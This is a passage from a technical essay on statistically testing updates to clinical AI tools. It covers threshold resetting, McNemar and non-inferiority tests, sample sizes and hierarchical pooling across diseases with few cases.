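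Finding enough cases can require screening many people. Stop TB Partnership's training course *Introduction to Threshold Selection* calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 confirmed cases. If 500 people in every 100,000 have TB, a programme has to screen 27,600 people to find them, and twice as many if it wants a separate group for testing.

When there are too few confirmed cases for this, a developer can set the new version's threshold so that it flags as many patients as the current version does, which requires no diagnoses. In Viet Nam, this would have given a threshold slightly above 0.480, close to the one the researchers chose using test results. It would have worked less well in rural South Africa, where version 6 at a threshold of 47 sent 23.7% of people for testing and found 82 of the 99 cases, while version 7 at a threshold of 20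 sent 33.5% and found 79. Raising version 7's threshold until it flagged 23.7% could not have found more than 79. Matching the number flagged keeps the workload steady, but the developer still has to check for missed cases.

### Sites and scanners

With version 6 of CAD4TB, the threshold for 90% sensitivity was between 51 and 54 on all five X-ray systems that Nzimande and colleagues examined. With version 7, it ranged from 7 to 39. A single threshold of 21 would miss too many cases on the system with a threshold of 7 and send too many people for testing on the system with a threshold of 39.

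Some of that range is probably due to chance. The system with a threshold of 39 had only 17 people with TB. To find at least 90% of them, the tool has to flag 16, so the threshold depends on one person's score, the second lowest. Version 6's scores also fell in a narrower band, which would make its thresholds look more alike. Still, the middle half of all scores covered 16 points with version 6 and 31 with version 7, about twice as wide, while the range of thresholds grew about tenfold. A developer who saw this should collect more cases from each system before relying on one threshold for all of them.

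Differences between sites can require a new threshold even after a model has passed a large test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography model on 115,973 past examinations from five screening services in England's NHS. When the researchers then ran the model at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that the distribution had shifted and had to reset the threshold.

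Separate thresholds for smaller and smaller groups soon bring little benefit. Chen and colleagues describe a Ugandan TB study in which thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Each extra threshold also has to be chosen again at the next update, from fewer cases. A site should get its own threshold only if its difference from other sites reappears in new patients.

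### Who should reset it

WHO advises programmes to set the threshold for each product, setting and population. In a Philippine project that Chen and colleagues describe, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. A clinic knows how many tests it can afford, but it often can't change the threshold itself. Stop TB Partnership tells users of TB software that only the manufacturer can do so. Fehr and colleagues add that manufacturers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, so a clinic may not know that it needs a new threshold.

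Some developers help set the threshold when a clinic first buys the product. The maker of CAD4TB, for example, analyses up to 200 local X-rays, half of them from people with TB, and suggests a threshold for programmes that buy through one international supplier. According to Stop TB Partnership, it offers this only once, so the programme needs another method when the next version arrives.

The developer should be responsible for measuring the shift, because it has both versions and, as Codlin and colleagues point out, programmes are unlikely to run two in parallel. It should not choose the operating point alone, since it has an interest in making the update look good and doesn't have to deal with the extra tests or missed cases. The arrangement in the Viet Nam study would suit routine updates. The researchers sent Lunit the X-rays with identifying details removed but kept the TB results.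 Lunit returned scores from both versions, and the researchers worked out the thresholds. A clinic could keep a set of X-rays with confirmed results for this purpose and add recent ones before each update.

Smaller clinics may need an outside body to reset the threshold for them. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes checking updates against PERFORMS, a British collection of test mammograms. Testing on a shared collection can show that scores have shifted, but it can't determine the right threshold for a clinic with different scanners or patients.

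Newer products give users more control over the threshold. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit*, reports that version 1.2 of Lunit's 3D mammography software has selectable thresholds. These let a clinic respond quickly, but a setting chosen for one version may carry over to the next. The developer can prevent this by making the installer require a new threshold instead of copying the old one. Chen and colleagues also recommend that programmes lock the version they use and have a plan for going back to it. Going back requires the developer to keep the old version available until the clinic has confirmed the new setting.

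## Comparing the two versions on the same cases

After choosing the candidate's threshold, the developer runs both versions on the same patients and marks each answer right or wrong. Testing them on separate groups would weaken the comparison, because one group might contain harder cases.

Only the negative and positive flips, which statisticians call discordant cases, affect the difference in accuracy. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that when two versions give the same output, the difference on that case is zero whatever the right answer is. By his estimate, old and new versions agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs. Accuracy also stays the same when the versions disagree but are both wrong, as when one suggests gout and the other arthritis for a patient with lupus.

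### McNemar's test

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 2,000 cases, and the candidate fixes 100 and breaks 60.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,540 | 60 |
| Incumbent wrong | 100 | 300 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. To judge whether luck could explain the gain, the developer can use a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips, the test calculates

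*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (100 − 60) / √160 ≈ 3.2.

A *z* value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here the p-value, the chance of an imbalance at least this large if the versions were equally accurate, is about 0.002. Treating the 80% and 82% as results from separate groups, when both versions were tested on the same patients, would give a *z* of only 1.6 and a p-value of 0.11.

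Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how much ignoring the pairing typically matters. If a language model is right half the time and its two versions differ in correctness on 10% of cases, the uncertainty looks about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the paired test, they could attribute a compressed model's 0.79-point fall in accuracy to real damage rather than noise.

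The 1,840 unchanged cases don't affect *z*, but they affect the size of the change as a percentage. A net gain of 40 cases is two percentage points out of 2,000 cases and ten out of 400. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, which saves computing time without weakening the test. A developer who does this still has to include the removed cases in the total, because a tolerance is a share of all patients with the disease.

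McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per case. When a tool's answers vary from run to run, the developer can average the runs for each case, take the difference between versions, and repeatedly resample the cases to see how much the mean difference varies. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) used this method with 400 cases, three runs of each, and a margin of three percentage points set in advance. The sample size was 400, not 1,200, because running a case again doesn't add another patient.

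### One disease with 20 cases

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 cases are patients with lupus, and the candidate misses four that the current version identified but identifies none that the current version missed. Recall for lupus has fallen by 20 percentage points, even though the test showed a significant gain overall.

The formula for *z* is unreliable with so few flips, so the developer calculates the probability directly. If each flip were equally likely to be better or worse, all four would be worse with probability 1/16 and all four better with probability 1/16, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. This is the smallest p-value four flips can produce, so the loss could not have been significant. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that this exact test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. In a slice of 20 cases, six flips for the worse are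 a loss of 30 percentage points.

The exact test is also stricter than necessary. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often it gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate should be close to 5%, but it averaged 2% overall and less than 1% with 30 pairs or fewer. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

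For the lupus cases, the mid-p value is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. A developer who tests only for losses can halve it to 0.031, which is significant. The update can therefore pass or fail on the same four patients depending on the form of the test, so the developer should choose the form in advance. The result is imprecise whichever form is used, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of lupus patients whose diagnosis the update breaks runs from 6% to 44%.

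### Three rules for releasing a candidate

A developer could read the lupus result as "no significant loss" and release the candidate. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares that rule with two others. In the table, *D* is the measured change on a slice, ε is the tolerance, and σ is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in *D*. For a 5% error rate, *z* is 1.645. The last column assumes a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of five and a standard error of ten, roughly the standard error for a slice of 20 cases.

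| Rule | Release if | Meaning | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable estimate | *D* ≥ −ε | The measured loss is within the tolerance | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | *D* + *z*σ ≥ −ε | The data don't prove a loss larger than the tolerance | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | *D* − *z*σ ≥ −ε | The data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance | 0.08% |

This damaging update passes the no-detected-harm rule more often than not, and the rule gets easier to pass as the evidence gets weaker. A developer with no lupus cases would detect no harm to lupus patients. Under the non-inferiority rule, a lack of evidence counts against the update.

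Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes the same distinction with the phrase "detection is not certification". He examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model performed as well as the original, and none came with an advance statement of how large a difference would still count as equal. In one of his own experiments, two compressed models' scores differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one model was right and the other was wrong. Showing that their scores were within two points of each other would have taken 2,730 questions.

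After release, it can be reasonable to presume that a model is sound until the data show otherwise. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitoring test that raises an alarm only when the data show a loss above a set threshold. Before release, the developer can still keep the incumbent, so the developer should have to show that the candidate is sound.

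Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of the three rules in simulations with 1, 8 or 32 slices and 512 cases per slice. The candidate scored 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the incumbent on each case. The tolerance was an average loss of 0.02. The harmful candidate had a true average loss of 0.022 on one slice and a true average gain of 0.08 on any others. The harmless candidate had a true average gain of 0.01 on every slice. Each error rate comes from 20,000 trials.

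| | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate released: acceptable estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful candidate released: no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful candidate released: non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmless candidate released: non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because it divides its 5% allowance for false alarms among them. With 32 slices, a loss blocks the release only if its p-value is below 0.16%.

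The 99.7% figure overstates the practical danger because the harmful candidate's loss was only 1.1 times the tolerance, and larger losses are easier to detect. But by the same arithmetic, the true loss on that slice would have to reach about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance, for the rule to block the candidate even half the time. Most disease slices also have far fewer than 512 cases.

### Why every slice can face the full test

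A developer who runs many tests usually has to make each one stricter, because some will give a false result by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A developer who requires non-inferiority on every slice doesn't need this correction to keep patients safe.

Suppose a candidate is unacceptably worse at recognising lupus but fine on 249 other diseases. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the lupus test, which it must pass to be released. Requiring it to pass the other 249 tests as well can only lower its chance of release.

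The same logic applies to trials in which a drug has to work on several outcomes at once. According to the FDA, this requirement makes a false conclusion that the drug works less likely than a single outcome would, but may make the trial more likely to miss a real benefit. Such trials do not need to adjust for multiple tests, according to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary of the agency's guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

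Requiring a pass on every slice can reject harmless candidates. In the simulation, with 512 cases per slice, a harmless candidate passed on a single slice 96% of the time but on all 32 only 24% of the time. With 128 cases per slice, it never passed on all 32 in 20,000 trials, and with 2,048 it almost always did. Adding an unnecessary Bonferroni correction at 512 cases per slice would have reduced the pass rate on all 32 to zero.

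The loss of power is smaller when the slices' chance errors are correlated, as they may be when the slices share many patients. When the simulated slices shared all their random variation, the harmless candidate passed all 32 slices in 96% of trials. Different diseases mostly have different patients, so a developer can't expect this correlation to help much.

### When a correction is needed

A correction for multiple tests is needed when any one success is enough, most commonly when a developer tests several candidates and releases whichever passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated sets of up to 100 candidates, every one of them slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one passed and was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 reduced harmful releases to 3.0%.

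Two other methods also kept harmful releases within the 5% limit. The developer can test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure, or pick one candidate on separate data and test only that one. The second method is simpler and allows an unlimited search beforehand. The simulated candidates passed or failed independently, but real candidates are often variants of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, so searching among them would probably lead to harmful releases less often than the simulated 97.5%.

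Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested release rules on real datasets. In each trial, a program picked the update that performed best on validation data from many candidates, and a release rule accepted or rejected it. Sunaryono then checked every accepted update on cases that weren't used to choose it. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates accepted for showing any gain were equal to or worse than the old model. Requiring a significant result from McNemar's test on the same validation data only reduced this to 12.0%, partly because McNemar's test compares accuracy, while the study judged updates by a different measure.

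Sunaryono's rule, BRIDGE, divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This cut the share of worthless or harmful updates to 1.1%, but BRIDGE also accepted fewer than half as many worthwhile ones.

On 12 clinical tasks, that share fell from 20% to zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all of the bad updates came from two health surveys. BRIDGE also checks only one overall measure. The clinical updates it accepted raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and a separate limit on false alarms might have prevented that increase.

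Repairing a failed candidate and retesting it on the same cases is another way of searching for a version that passes, so Zhang and colleagues require either new cases or a testing plan that allowed for further attempts from the start.

A developer also needs to correct for multiple comparisons when looking through the results for diseases that got worse. Suppose the 2,000 cases in the earlier example cover 100 diseases with 20 cases each. If the 60 negative flips were spread across the cases at random, there would still be about a one in five chance that some disease had four or more of them. The loss on lupus is therefore less surprising if the developer noticed it only by looking for the worst of 100 results. Correcting shortens the list of diseases to investigate, but a developer who then releases the candidate because no loss on the corrected list is significant is using the no-detected-harm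 rule again. The developer should also correct for all the diseases compared before advertising that an update is better at recognising one of them.

### A trial that always kept the incumbent

Zhang and colleagues also applied the non-inferiority rule to 1,797 real images of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. They trained a small neural network as the incumbent, then continued training it on only the digits 0 to 4. The network became much worse at recognizing the other digits, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and new weights to produce candidates about as accurate as the incumbent. They chose one blend using separate images and tested it with a tolerance of three points per digit. In all five runs, the blend failed and the procedure kept the incumbent.

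That might have been the right decision for an update designed to cause forgetting. The researchers then continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%. The blends were slightly less accurate, and they also failed in all five runs.

The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. It also used Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any score with fixed limits but allows for the largest possible variation in the results. With 36 images, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent on every digit to pass. The incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time, so not even a perfect candidate could have passed. Reducing the margin of error to three points would have taken about 6,700 images per digit.

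A test that accounts for how rarely the versions differ would need far fewer images. If one version were right and the other wrong on 5% of the images, about 340 images per digit would give an equally accurate candidate an 80% chance of passing on one digit. That is still more than nine times as many as the researchers had, so they would have had too few even with a better formula.

Blending can let a developer keep part of an update when the full update fails. In a simulation with eight slices, where only one part of the model caused a loss, blending the parts separately preserved 42% of the full update's gain, compared with 11% for blending the whole model in one proportion. Neither method released a harmful candidate in 4,000 trials. Blending the parts separately had no such advantage in the digits runs, so the benefit depends on whether the damage is confined to one part of the model.

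### How many cases a test needs

About 96 cases are enough to estimate one version's sensitivity to within ten percentage points, but ruling out a five-point drop between two versions usually takes more cases.

For a non-inferiority test on one disease, the number of cases is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d* / ε²,

where *d* is the share of discordant cases and ε is the tolerance. The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of passing a harmful candidate and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of *z*₂ sets the power, the chance that a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will pass, and is 0.84 for 80%. With 10% of cases discordant and a tolerance of five points, *n* is 2.49² × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 250 cases. If the developer tested each version on different patients and sensitivity was near 50%, each version would need about 1,240.

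Singh used this formula for compressed language models. Across 1,707 comparisons, he found that pairing typically cut the number of cases needed to about a quarter.

If 250 diseases all have to pass, 80% power for each is far too low, because the chance that they all pass is practically zero. For a 90% chance that they all pass, each needs a 99.96% chance of passing, which raises *z*₂ to 3.34 and the number of cases per disease to about 1,000.

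| Tolerance | Cases for one disease, 80% power | Cases per disease if all 250 must pass, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 250 |
| 5 points | 250 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 6,200 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases needed. That number also depends on the share of discordant cases, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for this share based on the two versions' sensitivities. If both sensitivities are 80%, the share can be anything from zero to 32%, which is the value if the versions' errors are unrelated. In the Qwen update that Sheng and Lu tested, about 26% of the questions were discordant. At that rate, a five-point tolerance would require about 650 cases for one disease.

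The table also assumes that the update does not change accuracy on the disease. If the candidate truly loses two points, which a five-point tolerance permits, the test has to distinguish a loss of two from a loss of five, which takes about 690 cases per disease. If the candidate gains two points, about 130 cases are enough.

With very few cases, hardly any result can pass. Even if a candidate breaks none of 20 cases, the data are still compatible with a long-run break rate of up to 14%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 cases with no negative flips.

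### Sorting conditions by severity

A symptom checker that covers 250 diseases would need about 250,000 confirmed cases to show non-inferiority on each of them with a five-point tolerance. The public Avey set has 400 vignettes for about as many diseases. A developer therefore can't certify an update separately for each of hundreds of diseases, and a rule that required this would keep the current version and its mistakes in place forever.

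Testing each condition separately is feasible when a tool covers only a few. The FDA (2026) cleared a triage tool from the Israeli company Aidoc that checks CT scans for 11 findings, including appendicitis and bowel obstruction. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, a summary of the clearance, reports that the test for diverticulitis used 280 scans and required both sensitivity and specificity above 80%. The tool's sensitivity was 98.6%. Because the 80% requirements are minimums rather than comparisons with an earlier version, an update that lowered sensitivity from 98.6% to 90% could still meet them.

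A developer with a long list of conditions can sort them into tiers by the harm a missed case causes, and save the most demanding test for the top tier. The table shows one way to do this for 250 diseases, assuming that 10% of cases are discordant. The numbers are illustrative.

| Tier | Requirement | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 emergencies, such as meningitis and heart attack | Non-inferiority on each, tolerance 5 points | 625 each, 6,250 in all |
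| 90 serious but slower diseases, such as lupus | Non-inferiority on the group, tolerance 2 points; a clinician reviews any disease with a net loss of 3 or more cases | 20 each, 1,800 in all |
| 150 minor conditions, such as colds | Non-inferiority on the group for unnecessary urgent referrals, tolerance 5 points | 250 in all |

This takes about 8,300 cases instead of 250,000. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass all three sets of tests about 61% of the time, and a better one would pass more often.

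The top tier has to stay short because the two-point tolerance worked out earlier for meningitis would raise the requirement from 625 cases per emergency to about 3,900. A developer who can't find that many cases can leave the handling of meningitis unchanged, if the software's design allows it. Otherwise the developer has to keep the incumbent version or accept a wider tolerance. A wider tolerance means more risk for patients with meningitis, so the developer should record that decision openly.

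In the middle tier, the group test measures recall across all the diseases in a group, so it can miss a large drop for any one disease. The candidate could miss all 20 lupus cases that the incumbent caught, and the group's recall would fall by only 1.1 points. The plan for comparing two models in *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) has a similar limit. About 500 cases are enough for its overall non-inferiority test, but each of the 27 subgroups has only about 18, so the plan treats subgroup results as exploratory.

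The clinician's review is meant to catch such losses, and it relies on the measured loss instead of a significance test. This is the better choice for small slices. In the 20-point example, the acceptable-estimate rule released the damaging update 6.7% of the time, while the no-detected-harm rule released it 55.8% of the time. But blocking release automatically whenever there is a measured loss would be too strict, because small slices often show a loss by chance.

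Reviewing only net losses of three or more cases keeps the work manageable. If the update left true accuracy unchanged for all 90 diseases, about three would still need a review. If the update fixes 5% of a disease's cases and breaks 25%, a true loss of 20 points, it triggers a review about 74% of the time. A true loss of ten points triggers one only about 39% of the time, so the developer needs more evidence than the 20 cases per disease to find most losses of that size.

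## Pooling evidence across conditions with few cases

With only 20 cases of a disease, a developer can measure a large loss of accuracy and still not know whether it is real. This problem was common in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026), which compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 groups of patients. Of the 156 groups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate a minimum size, only 57 had enough patients, and none of the groups that combined three characteristics did. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the study's test reported a difference 60.6% of the time.

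Judging each disease alone ignores evidence from the others. If accuracy barely changed for 89 diseases, a 20-point fall for the ninetieth is more likely to be due to chance than if accuracy had moved by 20 points for many diseases. A hierarchical model uses this information through partial pooling, which pulls each disease's measured change toward the average change, more strongly for diseases with fewer cases.

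### The weight on a disease's own cases

The standard version comes from survey statistics, where Fay and Herriot published it in 1979 for surveys with few responses from some areas. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI systems. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = *w* × (measured change for the disease) + (1 − *w*) × (average change),

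*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard error of the disease's measured change and τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true changes between diseases.

In the earlier lupus example, the candidate lost four of 20 cases and gained none. That 20-point loss has a standard error of about nine points. Suppose the average change across all diseases is a gain of two points. The last column assumes that the errors and the true changes follow normal distributions.

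| Assumed spread of true changes | Weight on the lupus cases | Pooled estimate | Chance that the true loss exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.10 | Loss of 0.2 points | 4.6% |
| 5 points | 0.24 | Loss of 3 points | 34% |
| 10 points | 0.55 | Loss of 10 points | 78% |

The estimate from the same four patients can therefore be almost no change or a serious loss, depending on the spread. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) includes a group of patients in a treatment policy only if a pooled model gives a high probability of enough benefit. A developer could apply a similar rule to updates, releasing any candidate with less than a 5% chance of a loss above five points. Under that rule, the developer would release this update at a spread of three points and block it at five or ten.

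With 200 lupus cases and the same 20-point loss, the standard error would be under three points. The pooled estimate would then be a loss of about ten points, even at a spread of three points.

Pooling is good at removing false alarms. Without it, about three diseases in 90 would trigger a clinician's review by chance, even though the software's accuracy on them had not changed. With a spread of three percentage points, pooling shrinks the estimated loss for a disease with a net loss of three cases in 20 from 15 points to about two.

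If none of the 20 cases flips, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the model treats the disease as perfectly measured. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by estimating one variance from all groups and dividing it by each group's size. In the paper's tests, confidence intervals based on this shared variance contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance missed it too often.

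### Tests on small groups of patients

Researchers first developed these methods to measure how well a single model serves different groups, not to compare two versions. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical model to a medical tool's scores for patients, using age, sex, race and other information, then simulated many scores for each group and calculated accuracy from those. In a simulated heart-risk task with a known right answer, at least one version of the method beat separate estimates for each group in all six settings, and the smallest groups gained most. But a version that was too simple for the data did much worse than separate estimates. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the model's fit on held-out cases and using separate estimates if the fit is poor.

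Herlihy and colleagues improved on this with data on diabetes patients in US hospitals. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, which they divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Three pooling methods, including one close to the formula above, were substantially more accurate than either model-based metrics or separate estimates for each group.

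One of the three, structured regression, estimates results for each group partly from data on other groups that share a characteristic, such as age band. It made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower without making them less reliable. It still did not detect differences between groups in the share of readmitted patients that the model missed, which is the measure closest to a loss of sensitivity. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as proof that the groups fared equally.

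Kawano and colleagues tested newer methods on an AI benchmark and on conversations with deployed AI agents, where they knew every outcome and could check the estimates. Pooled estimates were again more accurate than separate ones. The researchers also developed a score that estimates each method's error from the sample itself, which a developer can use to choose between pooled and separate estimates. Choosing by this score worked as well as using a separate validation sample. However, the score estimates overall error across all the groups, so the chosen method may still be badly wrong about one disease.

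### How pooling erases an isolated loss

Pooling gives better estimates on average by accepting larger errors for unusual groups. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that such shrinkage suits problems where errors are summed over many quantities. A release test needs to detect harm to patients with even one disease, so estimates that are good on average are not enough. When Herlihy and colleagues applied structured regression to speech recognition software, it pulled the estimates for the best-served and worst-served groups toward the mean. The worst-served group was Black men, whose problems such an audit is meant to reveal.

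Estimating the spread from the results does not solve this, because even a correct estimate hides a loss more thoroughly the more isolated the loss is. The usual method takes the variation between the measured changes and subtracts the variation expected by chance. Suppose 89 diseases truly gain two points each and lupus truly loses 20. The spread of the true changes is then only about 2.3 points, because lupus is just one disease in 90. With 20 lupus cases, the pooled estimate for lupus would be a slight gain.

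The estimate of the spread is also rough. If the true spread is three points, a test with 90 diseases and 20 cases each could easily produce an estimate anywhere from zero to five points. With only eight related diseases, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to nine. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a range of starting assumptions. A developer can do the same by calculating the result for several plausible spreads. If the decision changes depending on which spread is used, as it does for lupus, the test cases are not enough to decide.

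The closest evidence on how often pooling hides an exception comes from cancer research. A basket trial tests one drug on several cancers that share a mutation, often with few patients for each. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five cancers and set each method to give 10% false positives when the drug worked for none. When the drug worked for two, three or four of the cancers, plain pooling gave false positives for the others in 21.6% to 42.1% of trials. A disease for which an update makes the software less accurate, while accuracy improves for most others, is like a cancer that the drug doesn't help.

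Plain pooling also missed real exceptions more often. When the drug worked only for a cancer with seven patients, plain pooling detected this in 63.7% of simulated trials, compared with 69–70% for separate analysis and the other methods. In the real trial on which the simulations were based, none of the ten patients with colorectal cancer responded, but plain pooling estimated their response rate at 9.7%.

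The average can be a particularly bad guess for rare diseases. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the pooled model behind Medicare's published death rates for US hospitals, using claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They found that the model underestimated how poorly hospitals with few patients tended to perform, because it had too little data on each one and so predicted that each was close to average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) raises the question of whether that prediction is a discovery or an assumption.

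Retraining may reduce accuracy more for rare diseases than for common ones, and pooling also pulls the estimates for rare diseases hardest toward the average. For small hospitals, which may pose a similar problem, Silber and colleagues recommend including the number of patients in the model. A developer can likewise include the number of training cases for each disease, so that the pooled estimate for lupus moves toward the average for equally rare diseases. This corrects a bias that rare diseases share but still hides a loss that affects only lupus.

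### Leaving room for exceptions

A developer can replace the normal distribution of true changes with one with heavier tails, which assigns a higher probability to large changes. Basket trials often use a mixture called EXNEX, which allows each group to be either pooled with the others or estimated on its own. In the simulations by Daniells and colleagues, when the drug worked for four cancers out of five, EXNEX wrongly declared it effective for the fifth in 16.1% of trials. A stricter variant, which pooled a cancer only if its response rate exactly matched another's, reduced this to 11.2%.

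Allowing exceptions reduces the benefit of pooling. When the drug worked for all five cancers, EXNEX detected the effect 92.2% of the time, the stricter variant 89.8% and separate analysis 88.0%.

Suppose true changes have a spread of three points for most diseases and 20 points for a few exceptions. If the developer assumes that 1% of diseases are exceptions, the pooled estimate for lupus is a loss of about one point. The estimated loss rises to five points at 10% and 13 points at 50%, the share usually assumed in EXNEX. The result now depends on the assumed share as well as the two spreads. The developer can use past updates to choose a share, if it has replayed enough of them on enough diseases.

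An update can also affect one measure but not another. For example, it may make a tool miss lupus more often without changing how often the tool wrongly suggests lupus. In *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2026) propose a model in which a group can be an exception for a drug's benefit, its side effects or both. A developer could use the same structure for recall and false alarms.

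### Choosing which diseases to pool

Pooling is safer among diseases that the update is likely to affect in the same way. If the update adds a disease to a symptom checker, the natural group is the diseases that share its symptoms. If the update edits a rule or question, the natural group is every disease whose assessment uses that rule or question. Retraining a neural network doesn't single out particular diseases, so the developer has to group them by shared symptoms or similar patterns of past errors.

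Suppose five related diseases have 20 cases each and all lose ten percentage points of accuracy, because the update introduces errors in 15% of cases and corrects errors in 5%. For one disease, the standard error is about ten points, so the loss looks like noise. For the group of 100 cases, it is about four points, so the loss is unlikely to be noise. But if lupus alone loses 20 points, the group loses only four, so a group result can reveal a shared loss but can't rule out a loss in one disease. Like the slices, the groups have to be set before the developer sees the results.

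Groups can be nested. Kawano and colleagues arranged 34 types of task within five benchmarks, and their estimate for each type drew on data from its own benchmark as well as from the whole set. An estimate for lupus could similarly draw first on data from other autoimmune diseases and then on data from all diseases.

A developer can also move the estimate for a disease toward a prediction for that disease instead of toward an average. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, do this with machine-learning predictions and use the data to decide how much weight to give them. A developer could try it with results from simulated patients. If the simulation predicted a 26-point loss for lupus, and such predictions were typically wrong by 12 points, the pooled estimate would be a loss of about 22 points instead of nearly zero. Predictions can also be in the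 wrong direction, as Ubie's was for multiple sclerosis.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, have a language model grade many answers and people grade a few. They use other tasks to learn how the automatic grades relate to the human ones, then correct the estimate with human grades from the task in question. No task's result moves toward another's, so the method doesn't hide an exception the way plain pooling does. However, it needs many cases of each disease beyond the few that people grade, and a rare disease may not have them.

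### More cases and clinical review

With more cases, the result depends less on the assumptions. If the developer finds 80 more lupus cases and the loss across all 100 is still 20 points, the standard error falls to four points. The chance that the true loss exceeds five points is then about 65% if the assumed spread is three points and over 99% if it is ten, so the release gate blocks the update either way.

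*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to direct this effort when testing language models. The method stops testing questions whose results are already clear and uses further runs on the uncertain ones. Finding confirmed patients costs far more than extra runs, so a developer might start with the diseases where a missed case does most harm. Checking only the diseases where a loss has appeared is not enough, because the three-case trigger for a review misses about a quarter of true 20-point losses.

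New cases help only if they represent the patients who will use the tool. Kawano and colleagues sampled rated chatbot conversations so that answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included. The error in estimated satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the confidence intervals missed the true value far more often than they should. The same problem arises when a symptom checker's feedback comes mainly from users it diagnosed correctly, and neither pooling nor more replies will remove it.

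For dangerous diseases, clinicians can review every negative flip, whatever the pooled estimate is. A single case can reveal a fault that an average would hide. If the candidate missed a patient with meningitis because it no longer asks about a stiff neck, other patients will be affected too, and the developer doesn't need a significance test to justify a repair. Clinicians may also find that the reference diagnosis was wrong, or that the candidate's advice was just as safe.

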